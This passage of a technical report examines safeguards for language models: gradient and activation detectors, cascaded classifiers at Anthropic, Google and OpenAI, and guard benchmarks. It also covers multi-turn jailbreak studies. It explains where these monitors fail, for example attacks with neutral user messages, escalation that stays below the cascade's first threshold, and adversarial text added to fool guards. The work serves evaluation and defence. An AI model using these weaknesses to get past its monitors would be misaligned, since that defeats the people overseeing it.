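Here *a_t* stands for the activations after the model has processed the conversation up to turn *t*. A classifier then looks for patterns in these changes. In the bank conversation, the statement that the aunt must not find out might cause a large change, even though it isn't a request.

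### Gradients in a conversation

Some detectors use the model's gradients instead of its activations. A gradient records how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect a chosen error. A method called GradSafe pairs the user's text with a compliant opening, "Sure", and computes the gradient for that opening. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction on certain parameters, so the score is the cosine similarity between the new gradient and a stored reference:

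*S*(*x*) = cos(*g*(*x*), *g*_unsafe)

This costs more than a probe because the detector has to run the model forwards and backwards on each piece of text.

GradSafe is a detector designed for single prompts. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) extended it to conversations by scoring windows of consecutive user messages, without the assistant's replies, and taking the highest score.

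They measured how often a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. With Llama 3.1 and windows of three messages, the result was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic and 0.76 when they were real conversations from WildChat. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the harmless synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

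The real conversations were longer as well as messier, so realism alone may not explain the drop. Not every flag was a mistake, because some of these conversations contained jailbreak attempts, but the threshold would still have been unusable.

The next table gives the same measure for different windows, always comparing attacks with WildChat conversations. The human-written attacks come from a set of 537. The automated ones are 149 successful attacks in which another model gradually escalated its requests.

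| User messages per window | Llama, human-written attacks | Llama, automated escalation | Qwen, human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Whole conversation in one piece | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Adding context made detection worse on Llama. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to harmless messages pulling the combined gradient away from the unsafe direction. On Qwen, scoring the whole conversation worked best, although no setting was much better than guessing.

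Values below 0.5 mean that the detector usually scored successful escalation attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. The user messages in these attacks were neutral and formal, and the harmful material tended to appear in the assistant's replies, which were not part of the detector's input. An exchange classifier, or a probe that also covers the reply, would at least have that material as input.

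More history can also make a detector more accurate. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a different detector, JDPI, on individual user messages and then on all the user's messages so far. Adding the earlier messages raised its accuracy from 77.2% to 89.3% and lowered its false positive rate from 51.2% to 22.0%. The percentages imply a test of only about 224 conversations, 82 of them harmless. An operator would have to test how much history to supply for each combination of detector and model, using real conversations from its own service.

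## Combining cheap and expensive checks

An operator can use both a probe that needs almost no computation and a classifier that reads the text more carefully. In a cascade, a check that needs little computation covers all the traffic and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more. Anthropic had good reason to try this, because its exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

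### The cost of a second stage

Suppose the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first stage escalates a share *e* of the traffic. The average cost per exchange is

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a cascade from two exchange classifiers. The second stage came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first from an internal model that cost about a third as much to run. About 10% of the traffic reached the second stage. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

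*C* = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77% of the total compute. Halving the escalation rate would therefore save only about 12%, while halving the first stage's compute would save 38%. A probe uses almost no compute, so it makes a much better first stage. With *c*₁ near zero and 5.5% escalation, the rate in Anthropic's final system, the total falls to about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

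The cascade accounts for only part of the reduction in compute. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but the updated second-stage classifier alone already used three times less. This leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula gives. Rounding in the published figures may explain part of the gap.

The formula also assumes that an escalated exchange costs as much to check as any other, which may not hold in long conversations. The second classifier is a separate model, so it has to read the whole history the first time a conversation escalates. If each turn of a 20-turn conversation independently had a 5.5% chance of escalating, 68% of such conversations would reach the second stage at least once. Real escalations probably cluster in a few conversations on sensitive subjects, so the true share should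 be much lower. Still, an operator who wants to predict the bill should measure *e* as a share of the text to be checked rather than of exchanges.

### What the first stage can get wrong

A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation and may cause a short delay, but it doesn't block anyone. The second stage can't correct a miss, because it never receives the exchange.

The invented traffic from the start of this report, 10,000 messages of which 100 break the policy, shows the effect.

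| | Breaks the policy | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First stage escalates | 99 | 990 |
| Second stage then flags | 95 | 10 |
| Cascade lets through | 5 | 9,890 |

Used alone, the first stage would block 990 acceptable messages, which would make it useless to a bank. The second stage clears 980 of them, giving the whole cascade a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The share of violations that the cascade catches equals the share that the first stage escalates (99%) times the share of those that the second stage flags (96%). If the first stage escalated only 80 of the 100 violations, the cascade would miss 20 even with a perfect second stage.

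Developers therefore set the first threshold low. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose one at which the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming. They set the second threshold so that the second stage would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if it ran alone. A first threshold chosen this way depends on the collection of known attacks used to set it, and a new kind of attack could score below it.

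A cascade suits the conversation about the aunt's bank account well. A lightweight check of the sixth message alone can't distinguish the intruder from the carer, but it can escalate both to a second stage that can read all six turns. Conversations in which no turn looks suspicious enough to escalate are harder, because the more capable classifier never reads the turns together.

### Averaging a probe and a classifier

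Once the cheap check has escalated an exchange to the expensive one, the operator has a score from each and can combine them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested several pairs of classifiers by taking a weighted average of their logits. A probe paired with the Haiku-based classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Pairing two text classifiers took more compute but helped only modestly.

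The reason is that averaging helps most when two classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose each score contains a random error with variance *σ*², and the errors have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the error in their average is

*σ*² × (1 + *ρ*) / 2

If *ρ* is 1, both classifiers make the same mistakes and averaging them does not reduce the error. Averaging reduces the typical error by less than 3% if *ρ* is 0.9 and by 19% if *ρ* is 0.3.

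Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how similarly the classifiers ranked a set of jailbreak attempts. The probe agreed with a text classifier less than two text classifiers agreed with each other, although all of them were trained on the same kind of data. The probe reads the internal states of the answering model, which has to decipher a disguised request before it can help. A smaller, separate classifier may be unable to do this, which would explain why the probe and the text classifier fail on different attacks.

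Low agreement could also mean that one classifier is noisier, so the drop in successful attacks is the stronger evidence. That drop may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best weights using the same test set they reported results on. This probably matters little, since equal weights did almost as well.

Anthropic's production system uses a probe as its first stage. For exchanges that the probe escalates, the final score is

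*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0. If a disguised attack gets 3 from the probe and −2 from the classifier, its final score is 0.75 and the system stops it. If a student's chemistry question gets 2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier, its final score is −0.7 and it passes. The classifier's correction in the second case is useful because the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

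The classifier can't correct the probe's misses in the same way. An attack that scored −3 on the probe and 6 on the classifier would have a final score of 1.05, which is high enough to flag. But with a probe score that low, the system would probably never send the attack to the classifier.

### Four systems compared

In December 2025, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the production system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

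The table compares the number of high-risk failures (attacks that worked on more than five of the eight questions) for this system and its three predecessors. The intervals show the underlying failure rates reasonably compatible with each count, if failures occur independently and at random (a Poisson distribution).

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk failures | Red-team queries | Failures per thousand queries (95% interval) | Refusals on live traffic |
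|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large. Sharma and colleagues found that an earlier pair of classifiers added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model. If the older system in the table added a similar amount, the production system would add less than 1%.

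The ranking by robustness is much less certain. All four intervals overlap, and the production system's interval extends above the older system's measured rate of 0.019. The production system would still have had at most one failure about half the time if it were as robust as the two-stage cascade, and about 15% of the time if it were as robust as the older system.

Pooling the three systems built on exchange classifiers gives better evidence. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, or 0.008 per thousand. If they were no more robust than the older system, a result at least this favourable would occur between 4% and 5% of the time. The pooled result supports judging replies in context, but it can't show that adding a probe made the system harder to break.

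Even the pooled comparison depends on doubtful assumptions, because one tester who finds a weakness may report several variants of it. The main models and the testing also differed between systems. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on every question.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, testers never got the production system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They found one high-risk failure, which took 30 hours to find. However, the older system answered all eight questions in that much detail only four times in 695,000 queries. At that rate, a test of 198,000 queries would find no such failure about a third of the time.

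The bounty programme also gave an incomplete picture of the two-stage cascade. Nobody in the programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions, but a footnote in the paper reports that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't report whether those experts later attacked the production system, so the lack of a universal jailbreak in the bounty programme is weak evidence that the system can withstand attackers that skilled.

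The production system also had a higher refusal rate, flagging 0.050% of live traffic compared with 0.036% for the two-stage cascade, or about 140 more exchanges per million. The two measurements come from different periods, so the difference may partly reflect changes in what people were asking.

Anthropic kept the basic design for later models. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes cyber safeguards for Claude Fable 5 that first check the model's activations, then have a classifier make the final decision. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable at cyberattacks. Fable 5.1's classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

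These safeguards also determine who can use a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

### Two thresholds on Gemini

Anthropic's cascade asks for a second opinion whenever the probe's score is high. Google DeepMind's experimental cascade for detecting cyberattack requests does so only when the score is in the middle. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂:

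- If the probe's score is at or below *τ*₁, the prompt passes.
- If the score is between *τ*₁ and *τ*₂, a prompted Gemini model decides.
- If the score is at or above *τ*₂, the cascade flags the prompt.

This avoids running a second check on obvious attacks as well as on obviously harmless prompts. The drawback is that if the probe gives a harmless prompt a very high score, the language model can't correct the mistake.

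To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with Gemini deciding every case. They then hand cases over to the probe step by step from the two ends of its score range, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per Gemini call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that Gemini gets wrong. An operator who wants a deferral rate between two settings can randomly split the traffic between them. For example, running half the traffic at 2% deferral and half at 8% gives 5% overall.

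The cascade had the lowest error when it deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its error was then lower than that of Flash alone (2.04%) or the selected probe (2.64%). Error here is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. They also drew the curve from test results, so its lowest point may be partly due to luck. It is safer to conclude that the cascade is about as accurate as Flash alone and far cheaper. Using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results for the money.

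The paper reports that the cascade costs roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash. By the formula, a cascade that uses an almost free probe and defers 8% of cases should cost about a twelfth as much as Flash. The two figures may come from different settings. Both could also be right if the deferred prompts were about a quarter of the average length, which is possible in a test where some prompts ran to a million tokens.

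At its usual threshold, the selected probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash. The cascade can catch missed attacks that score just below that threshold, but not those that score at or below *τ*₁. The published curve combines all the test sets, so it doesn't show how many multi-turn attacks the cascade recovers.

### OpenAI's checks on GPT-6 Astra

A first stage can also check for a subject rather than for signs of an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor that covers all conversations. Fast classifiers determine whether the content relates to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. If any classifier flags it, the content goes to a safety reasoner, a model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. The reasoner compares the reply with a list of threats and blocks the reply if it falls into a high-risk category.

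Detecting a topic is easier than detecting bad intent, so the first tier can be a simple topic check. It may escalate a virologist's conversations all day, which is harmless if the second tier judges well. However, any mistakes the second tier makes will fall mostly on people who work in fields like virology.

Some of the topical classifiers read activations, and others are updated versions of the ones OpenAI used on earlier models. Escalating when any one of them flags the content reduces misses, and the size of the reduction again depends on how different their errors are. If two classifiers each miss 4% of relevant content, the share that both miss is 0.16% when their errors are independent and 4% when their errors always coincide. OpenAI also trains the model's own refusals on biology separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail together.

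A separate set of activation classifiers works while the reply is streaming, for higher-risk uses:

1. The classifiers look for patterns in the activations which suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful.
2. If they find such a pattern, the system pauses the text on its way to the user.
3. A second check determines whether the content really is harmful, and the safety reasoner receives the conversation.
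4. The system blocks the reply if the check confirms the harm, and otherwise resumes it.

This delays only suspicious replies, whereas a buffer holds back every sentence. If 5% of replies paused for two seconds (invented figures), the average delay would be a tenth of a second, but users who repeatedly triggered the pause would wait longer on average. Before the launch, OpenAI warned that its extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

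The cascade also makes it practical to use a reasoning guard like gpt-oss-safeguard, which would be too slow to run on every message. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than such a guard, though they need retraining when the policy changes.

The system card reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards in place. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed a smaller share of harmless requests (95.3%, down from 99%). These results combine the model's own refusals with the monitor's, so they don't show how much the cascade contributed.

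OpenAI also told four private red-teaming firms which stage had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary users don't get. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations.

### Asking the model that had the conversation

Asking the main model to assess a conversation, like using a probe, reuses work that the model has already done. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation after each of Claude's replies. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a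 one-sentence explanation. Because the reply to the user is already finished by then, this check helps to find misuse rather than to stop a particular answer.

The model's intermediate results for the conversation are still in memory, so the check mainly requires it to process the added instruction and generate a few tokens. A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation from the beginning. Reusing the results saves the most computation in long conversations, where checking only the newest message is least reliable.

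On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These rates are measured against the other classifier's verdicts, so harm that both overlooked doesn't count as a miss. Self-assessment may also repeat the model's original mistake, since an argument that persuades Claude to help may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless.

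If conversations reached the stronger classifier only through self-assessment, the classifier would never receive 22% of the conversations it would flag. Anthropic instead uses self-assessment alongside its other checks. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

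## How guardrails are tested on single messages and on conversations

A published safety score can describe a guard model by itself, a main model with no guardrail, or the whole system that a customer uses. A good score for the whole system could come from the guardrail or from the main model's own training, and a product may still be safe if its main model scores badly without a guardrail. Many of the best-known tests also use one message per case, so they can't measure what happens when a user tries again after a refusal.

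### Precision, recall, F1 and attack success rate

Suppose the bank tests a guard on 100 messages that break its policy and 100 acceptable ones. The guard flags 80 of the violations and 10 of the acceptable messages. Its precision is 89%, because 80 of its 90 flags are correct. Its recall is 80%, because it catches 80 of the 100 violations. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 84%.

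Testers then reword the 80 messages that the guard caught, and 24 of them get through. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, is 24 out of 80, or 30%. A tester who counted all 100 violations, including the 20 that the guard missed before any rewording, would report 44%.

An attack on a main model succeeds when the model writes a harmful reply. In large tests, another language model usually classifies replies as harmful or harmless.

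F1 depends on the share of messages that break the policy as well as on the guard. If that share were only 1%, this guard's F1 would be 14%.

### Guard models on fixed sets of messages

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guards from Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute on 7,232 user messages. Artificial Analysis, a firm that specialises in testing AI models, made the comparison in 2026 in partnership with NVIDIA, which publishes several of the guards tested. The firm reports that it did the analysis independently, and it published the prompts it wrote so that others can check the work.

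The messages come from three public sets. WildGuardTest supplied 1,699 messages, some synthetic and some written by people. ToxicChat supplied 5,083 real messages to a chatbot demonstration, about 7% of them toxic. The remaining 450 are from XSTest, which people wrote to expose needless refusals. Of these, 250 are safe messages that contain alarming words and 200 are unsafe.

The headline score is the plain average of the three F1 scores, which keeps ToxicChat from dominating the result but makes one XSTest message count about 11 times as much as one ToxicChat message. F1 scores on different datasets also aren't directly comparable, since a guard that flagged every message would score about 13 on ToxicChat and 62 on XSTest.

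For this reason, the separate figures for recall and specificity (the share of acceptable messages that the guard passes) are more useful than the average. Artificial Analysis found that some guards catch more harmful messages but also block more acceptable ones, and concluded that the best choice depends on the product. A clinical tool may need high recall, while a creative-writing tool may need high specificity.

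The comparison covers only what users write. Some of these guards can also judge replies, but Artificial Analysis left that part of their input empty. It lists conversations and tool calls among the things future tests should cover.

Kang and colleagues built a broader set, GuardSet-X, from more than 150 official policy documents. It has over 100,000 examples in eight fields, and unsafe examples have safe counterparts on the same topic. The table gives F1 scores for six of the 19 guards in five areas.

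| Guard | Messaging | EU AI Act | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 76.8 | 50.8 | 85.9 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 46.7 | 50.4 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

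No guard scores best in every field, and most do very poorly in at least one. Safe and unsafe examples are about equally common in GuardSet-X, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7. None of the 19 guards reached that score on code. Flagging everything would be useless in practice, but F1 doesn't count the acceptable content a guard correctly lets through.

This affects Kang and colleagues' conclusion that larger guards aren't always better, which they infer from the small version of Llama Guard 3 having a higher average F1 than the large one (48.5 against 42.3). The small guard's recall was between 44% and 53% in every area, and its F1 was similar, which is what flagging at random would produce. On messaging, the larger guard caught slightly more violations (49% against 44%), and about 80% of its flags were correct, compared with 50% for the small guard. The small guard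 may have had trouble with the input format. Whatever the reason, its higher average reflects how F1 is calculated more than it reflects the effect of size.

Most of the guards also missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. On social media content, their average precision was 70% and their average recall was 48%.

Rankings can change completely when someone tries to fool the guards. Kang and colleagues took examples that five of the strongest guards had all caught and added text designed to mislead the guards. On ordinary examples, the larger Granite Guardian model has an average F1 score of about 75 and WildGuard about 72. Granite Guardian let through 93% of the altered examples, while WildGuard let through 20%.

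### How labels and training data affect the rankings

Microsoft's Azure service screens mainly for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so it should not be expected to flag insider trading. Its score of 0.0 on finance reflects the topics it covers rather than how well it detects the content it is meant to catch.

Disagreement is harder to spot when two policies cover the same topics but differ on what counts as unsafe. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for configurable guards treats a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as safe. NVIDIA's template for one of its own guards lists "Sexual" and "Profanity" among the unsafe categories. Tests then score both kinds of guard against the labels of whoever made the test set.

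A small difference between a guard's policy and a benchmark's labels can lower the guard's score substantially. Suppose a guard applies its own policy perfectly, and that policy differs from ToxicChat's labels only in forbidding 2% of the messages labeled acceptable. The guard would produce about 95 false positives alongside roughly 356 correct flags, reducing its precision to 79% and its F1 by 12 points to 88. Many gaps between leading guards are smaller than 12 points. Qwen3Guard's score on ToxicChat changes by 14 points depending only on how the operator treats its "controversial" label.

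A guard scores higher when the same people labeled its training data and the test set, because it has learned how those people judge borderline cases. The Allen Institute made both WildGuard and WildGuardTest, which accounts for a third of the headline score, so WildGuard has this advantage even if no test message was in its training data. Llama Guard had the same advantage on Meta's own test set.

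Another problem with old public test sets, such as ToxicChat and XSTest from 2023, is that developers can train on them, accidentally or deliberately. GuardSet-X is based on official rules instead of one company's list, which helps with labels, but its examples are public too.

An operator should therefore use a ranking to shortlist guardrails, then test those on a few hundred messages from its own service, labelled under its own policy. The results will be a better guide than a three-point gap on somebody else's test.

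### Conversations written in advance

GuardSet-X includes conversations in which the user's intent emerges gradually, and guards did better on these than on single messages. Of the 14 guards strong enough to compare, 12 had a higher F1 on conversations about code and 13 on conversations about cybersecurity, with an average gain of more than five points.

This seems to contradict the idea that conversations are harder to guard than single messages. The guard probably has more evidence in these tests because it receives a transcript in which the user has already revealed their intent. In a live service, a guard has to act at every turn, including those before the user reveals their intent.

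*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tests main models on prepared conversations. It contains 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns, in Chinese and English, covering 22 scenarios from healthcare to sport. In each dialogue, a person played the user and steered the conversation towards something harmful, using one of seven general strategies, while GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM played the assistant. Experts then reviewed every dialogue twice.

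In the test, another language model rates each reply from 1 to 10 for whether it recognises the risk, handles it well and stays consistent. The dialogue's score is that of its worst turn. This rule makes sense for safety because nine good replies don't undo one that gives away the dangerous part. But a ten-turn dialogue has more chances to fail than a three-turn one, so scores for dialogues of different lengths are hard to compare.

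The main limitation is that the conversation history is fixed. The tested model continues a dialogue in which another model wrote the earlier replies. Even if the tested model would have refused at the second turn, the test puts it into a third turn where the assistant has cooperated so far. The user's next message also doesn't respond to what the tested model just wrote.

A fixed history makes the test cheap to run, repeatable and the same for every model, but it measures how a model behaves in a conversation it did not help produce. Cao and colleagues report that one of their judge models agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. That is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models whose scores differ by a tenth of a point, as many in their results do.

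### Four turns with a live attacker

In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) tested what happens when the user reacts to the model's replies. They took 466 questions a patient might ask a medical chatbot and turned each into a four-turn conversation. A judge model rated every reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a full violation), and 3 or above counted as unsafe. The tested models had no system prompt or guardrail.

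Sheoran and Hao used three versions of the follow-up messages. In the simplest, they generated the messages once and reused them regardless of how the model answered. In another, an attacker model reworded the messages after each reply but followed a fixed order of tactics. In the live version, the attacker model read the whole conversation and chose its own tactics.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies at each turn. The bottom row belongs to the guardrail experiment described further on.

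| Main model | Follow-up messages | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Fixed | 34.5 | 50.9 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Reworded | 34.3 | 54.9 | 54.5 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Live | 34.8 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Live | 31.8 | 28.3 | 10.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with a classifier | Live | 17.2 | 46.1 | 29.0 | 26.6 |

Rewording hardly helped the attacker, but choosing its tactics freely added 19 percentage points to the failure rate at the fourth turn. A test with scripted follow-ups would have put GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate at about 60%, but a modest attacker model could push it to nearly 80%.

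On the opening question, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two main models, were only three points apart, a difference that could easily be chance. By the fourth turn, GPT-4.1-mini was failing 19 times as often as Claude. The exact ratio is uncertain because Claude's 4.1% failure rate represents only 19 replies, but the large gap is reliable. Someone choosing between the models on single-message scores would have considered them equally safe.

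Claude seems to have become more likely to detect the manipulation as the pressure continued. It explicitly mentioned the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth replies.

Almost all of the rise from 35% to nearly 80% comes at the second turn, so it mainly reflects what happens the first time a user pushes back, rather than a gradual weakening over the conversation. About half of the attacker's second messages only restated the request. Most of the unsafe replies were partial failures. At the fourth turn, only 38 of the 466 replies got the worst rating.

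The study also does not isolate the effect of the conversation. A worried patient might ask many of the opening questions, but the follow-ups come from a model instructed to extract harmful advice. Some of the rise may therefore come from worse requests rather than from the conversation history. Sending each second message in a fresh conversation would have separated the two effects.

The judge received only the latest message and reply, so it couldn't detect harm that depends on earlier turns. It was also the same model as the attacker, GPT-4o-mini, which Sheoran and Hao acknowledge may have affected its ratings.

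Using a model as the attacker can distort these tests. When Sheoran and Hao used Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, it refused to play the attacker in 8% of conversations at the second turn and 54% at the fourth. Their software passed these refusals to the model under test as if a user had written them. The model answered them safely, which made it look more robust than it was.

The Claude attacker was stronger when it cooperated. At the second turn, before most of its refusals, 49% of the Claude defender's replies were unsafe, compared with 28% against the weaker attacker. Claude's lowest scores for unsafe replies therefore depend partly on which model was attacking.

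### An input classifier in the same study

Sheoran and Hao then added a guardrail. Before each reply, a prompted classifier (GPT-4.1-mini again) read the conversation and sorted the newest message into one of five risk categories or "benign". If it chose a risk category, the system named the risk and the behaviour expected of the assistant in a note attached to the message, but never blocked anything.

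At the fourth turn, the share of unsafe replies fell from 78.8% to 26.6%. The second turn remained the weakest, with 46.1% of replies unsafe.

The classifier achieved this even though it chose the right category less than half the time by the fourth turn. It usually mistook one risk for another, and the note was still added. It labeled only 1.5% of the fourth messages benign.

That last figure could also mean that the classifier would label almost any message as risky. Treating more than 98% of messages as risky is almost the same as attaching the note to every message, which needs no classifier. Sheoran and Hao didn't run the classifier on harmless four-turn conversations, so they didn't show that it was detecting attacks.

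They did measure false alarms on 100 harmless single messages from XSTest, and the classifier flagged 45. They rightly say this rate would be unacceptable for clinical use. But XSTest messages are written to sound alarming and aren't patients' questions, so the rate for ordinary patients could be much lower. The rate for an anxious patient on a fourth message could be higher. With 100 messages, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

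With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet flagged 16 of the 100 and missed fewer than 1% of the harmful single messages, while GPT-4.1-mini missed 5.4%. So a better classifier could probably have kept much of the benefit with far fewer false alarms, although the study didn't test this in the conversations.

### Cisco's paired tests

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on single prompts and on conversations. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn test had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, with an attacker that could adapt. The table shows attack success rates for some of the models.

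| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 looked nearly as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but failed more than twice as often in conversations. All three Amazon models tested did much better in conversations than on single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of the 15 models despite failing a third of the single prompts.

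The single prompts rely on tricks of wording and format, while the conversations use strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation. A difference between the columns therefore combines the effect of more turns with the effect of different attacks, so it doesn't show that Amazon's models become safer as people talk to them. The comparison of Grok with and without reasoning is easier to interpret because the attacks were the same. Reasoning halved the multi-turn rate.

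The rates are shares of attacks, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. Claude Opus 4.5's 11.2% could therefore mean that the model failed on every attack in about one conversation in nine, or that it failed once in up to half of them. The difference matters a lot to an operator worried about a single dangerous answer.

Cisco sells security products for AI systems, and its report links to a leaderboard on the website of one of them. An earlier Cisco study of open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), says it aims to inform readers about "the value of professional AI security solutions". Cisco's business benefits from findings that models are unsafe without added protection. The figures may still be right, but Cisco also chose the prompts, favouring ones that tend to work. Conley and Chang relied on Cisco's own labels for which attempts succeeded and did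 not recheck them. They say that the results describe models without system prompts or content filters, not finished products.

### Which layer a score describes

OpenAI's jailbreak scores for GPT-6 Astra also measure the model's own training, without the guardrails. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI's attacker models had designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. To check that Astra could also refuse attacks it hadn't seen in training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in that training.

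The OpenAI system card also describes a multi-turn test, in which attackers probe the model, read its answers and adjust their approach. Astra did better than its predecessors in this test, which was also run with the production classifiers off.

Anthropic's best-known multi-turn test is run with the safeguards on. For the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had an automated attacker try to complete a short offensive cyber task over 400 turns, restarting or going back to an earlier point whenever something blocked it. Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models compared, has no classifiers that block cyber requests, so part of Fable 5's advantage over it comes from adding a guardrail rather than improving one.

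Most of the 400-turn tasks were very simple, and some involved only encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not found a successful jailbreak of the production system on more realistic tasks. The attacker could also restart and rewind, so the test is more like many attempts at short conversations than one conversation of 400 turns.

| Test | What it tests | Does the attacker adapt? | Harmless cases |
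|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Guard alone | No | Single messages |
| GuardSet-X | Guard alone | Only in the attacked examples | Messages and conversations |
| SafeDialBench | Main model alone | No | None |
| Sheoran and Hao | Main model, then with a classifier | Yes, in the live version | 100 single messages |
| Cisco | Main model alone | Yes, in conversations | None |
| OpenAI, multi-turn jailbreaks | Main model alone | Yes | None |
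| Anthropic, 400 turns | Main model with safeguards | Yes | None |

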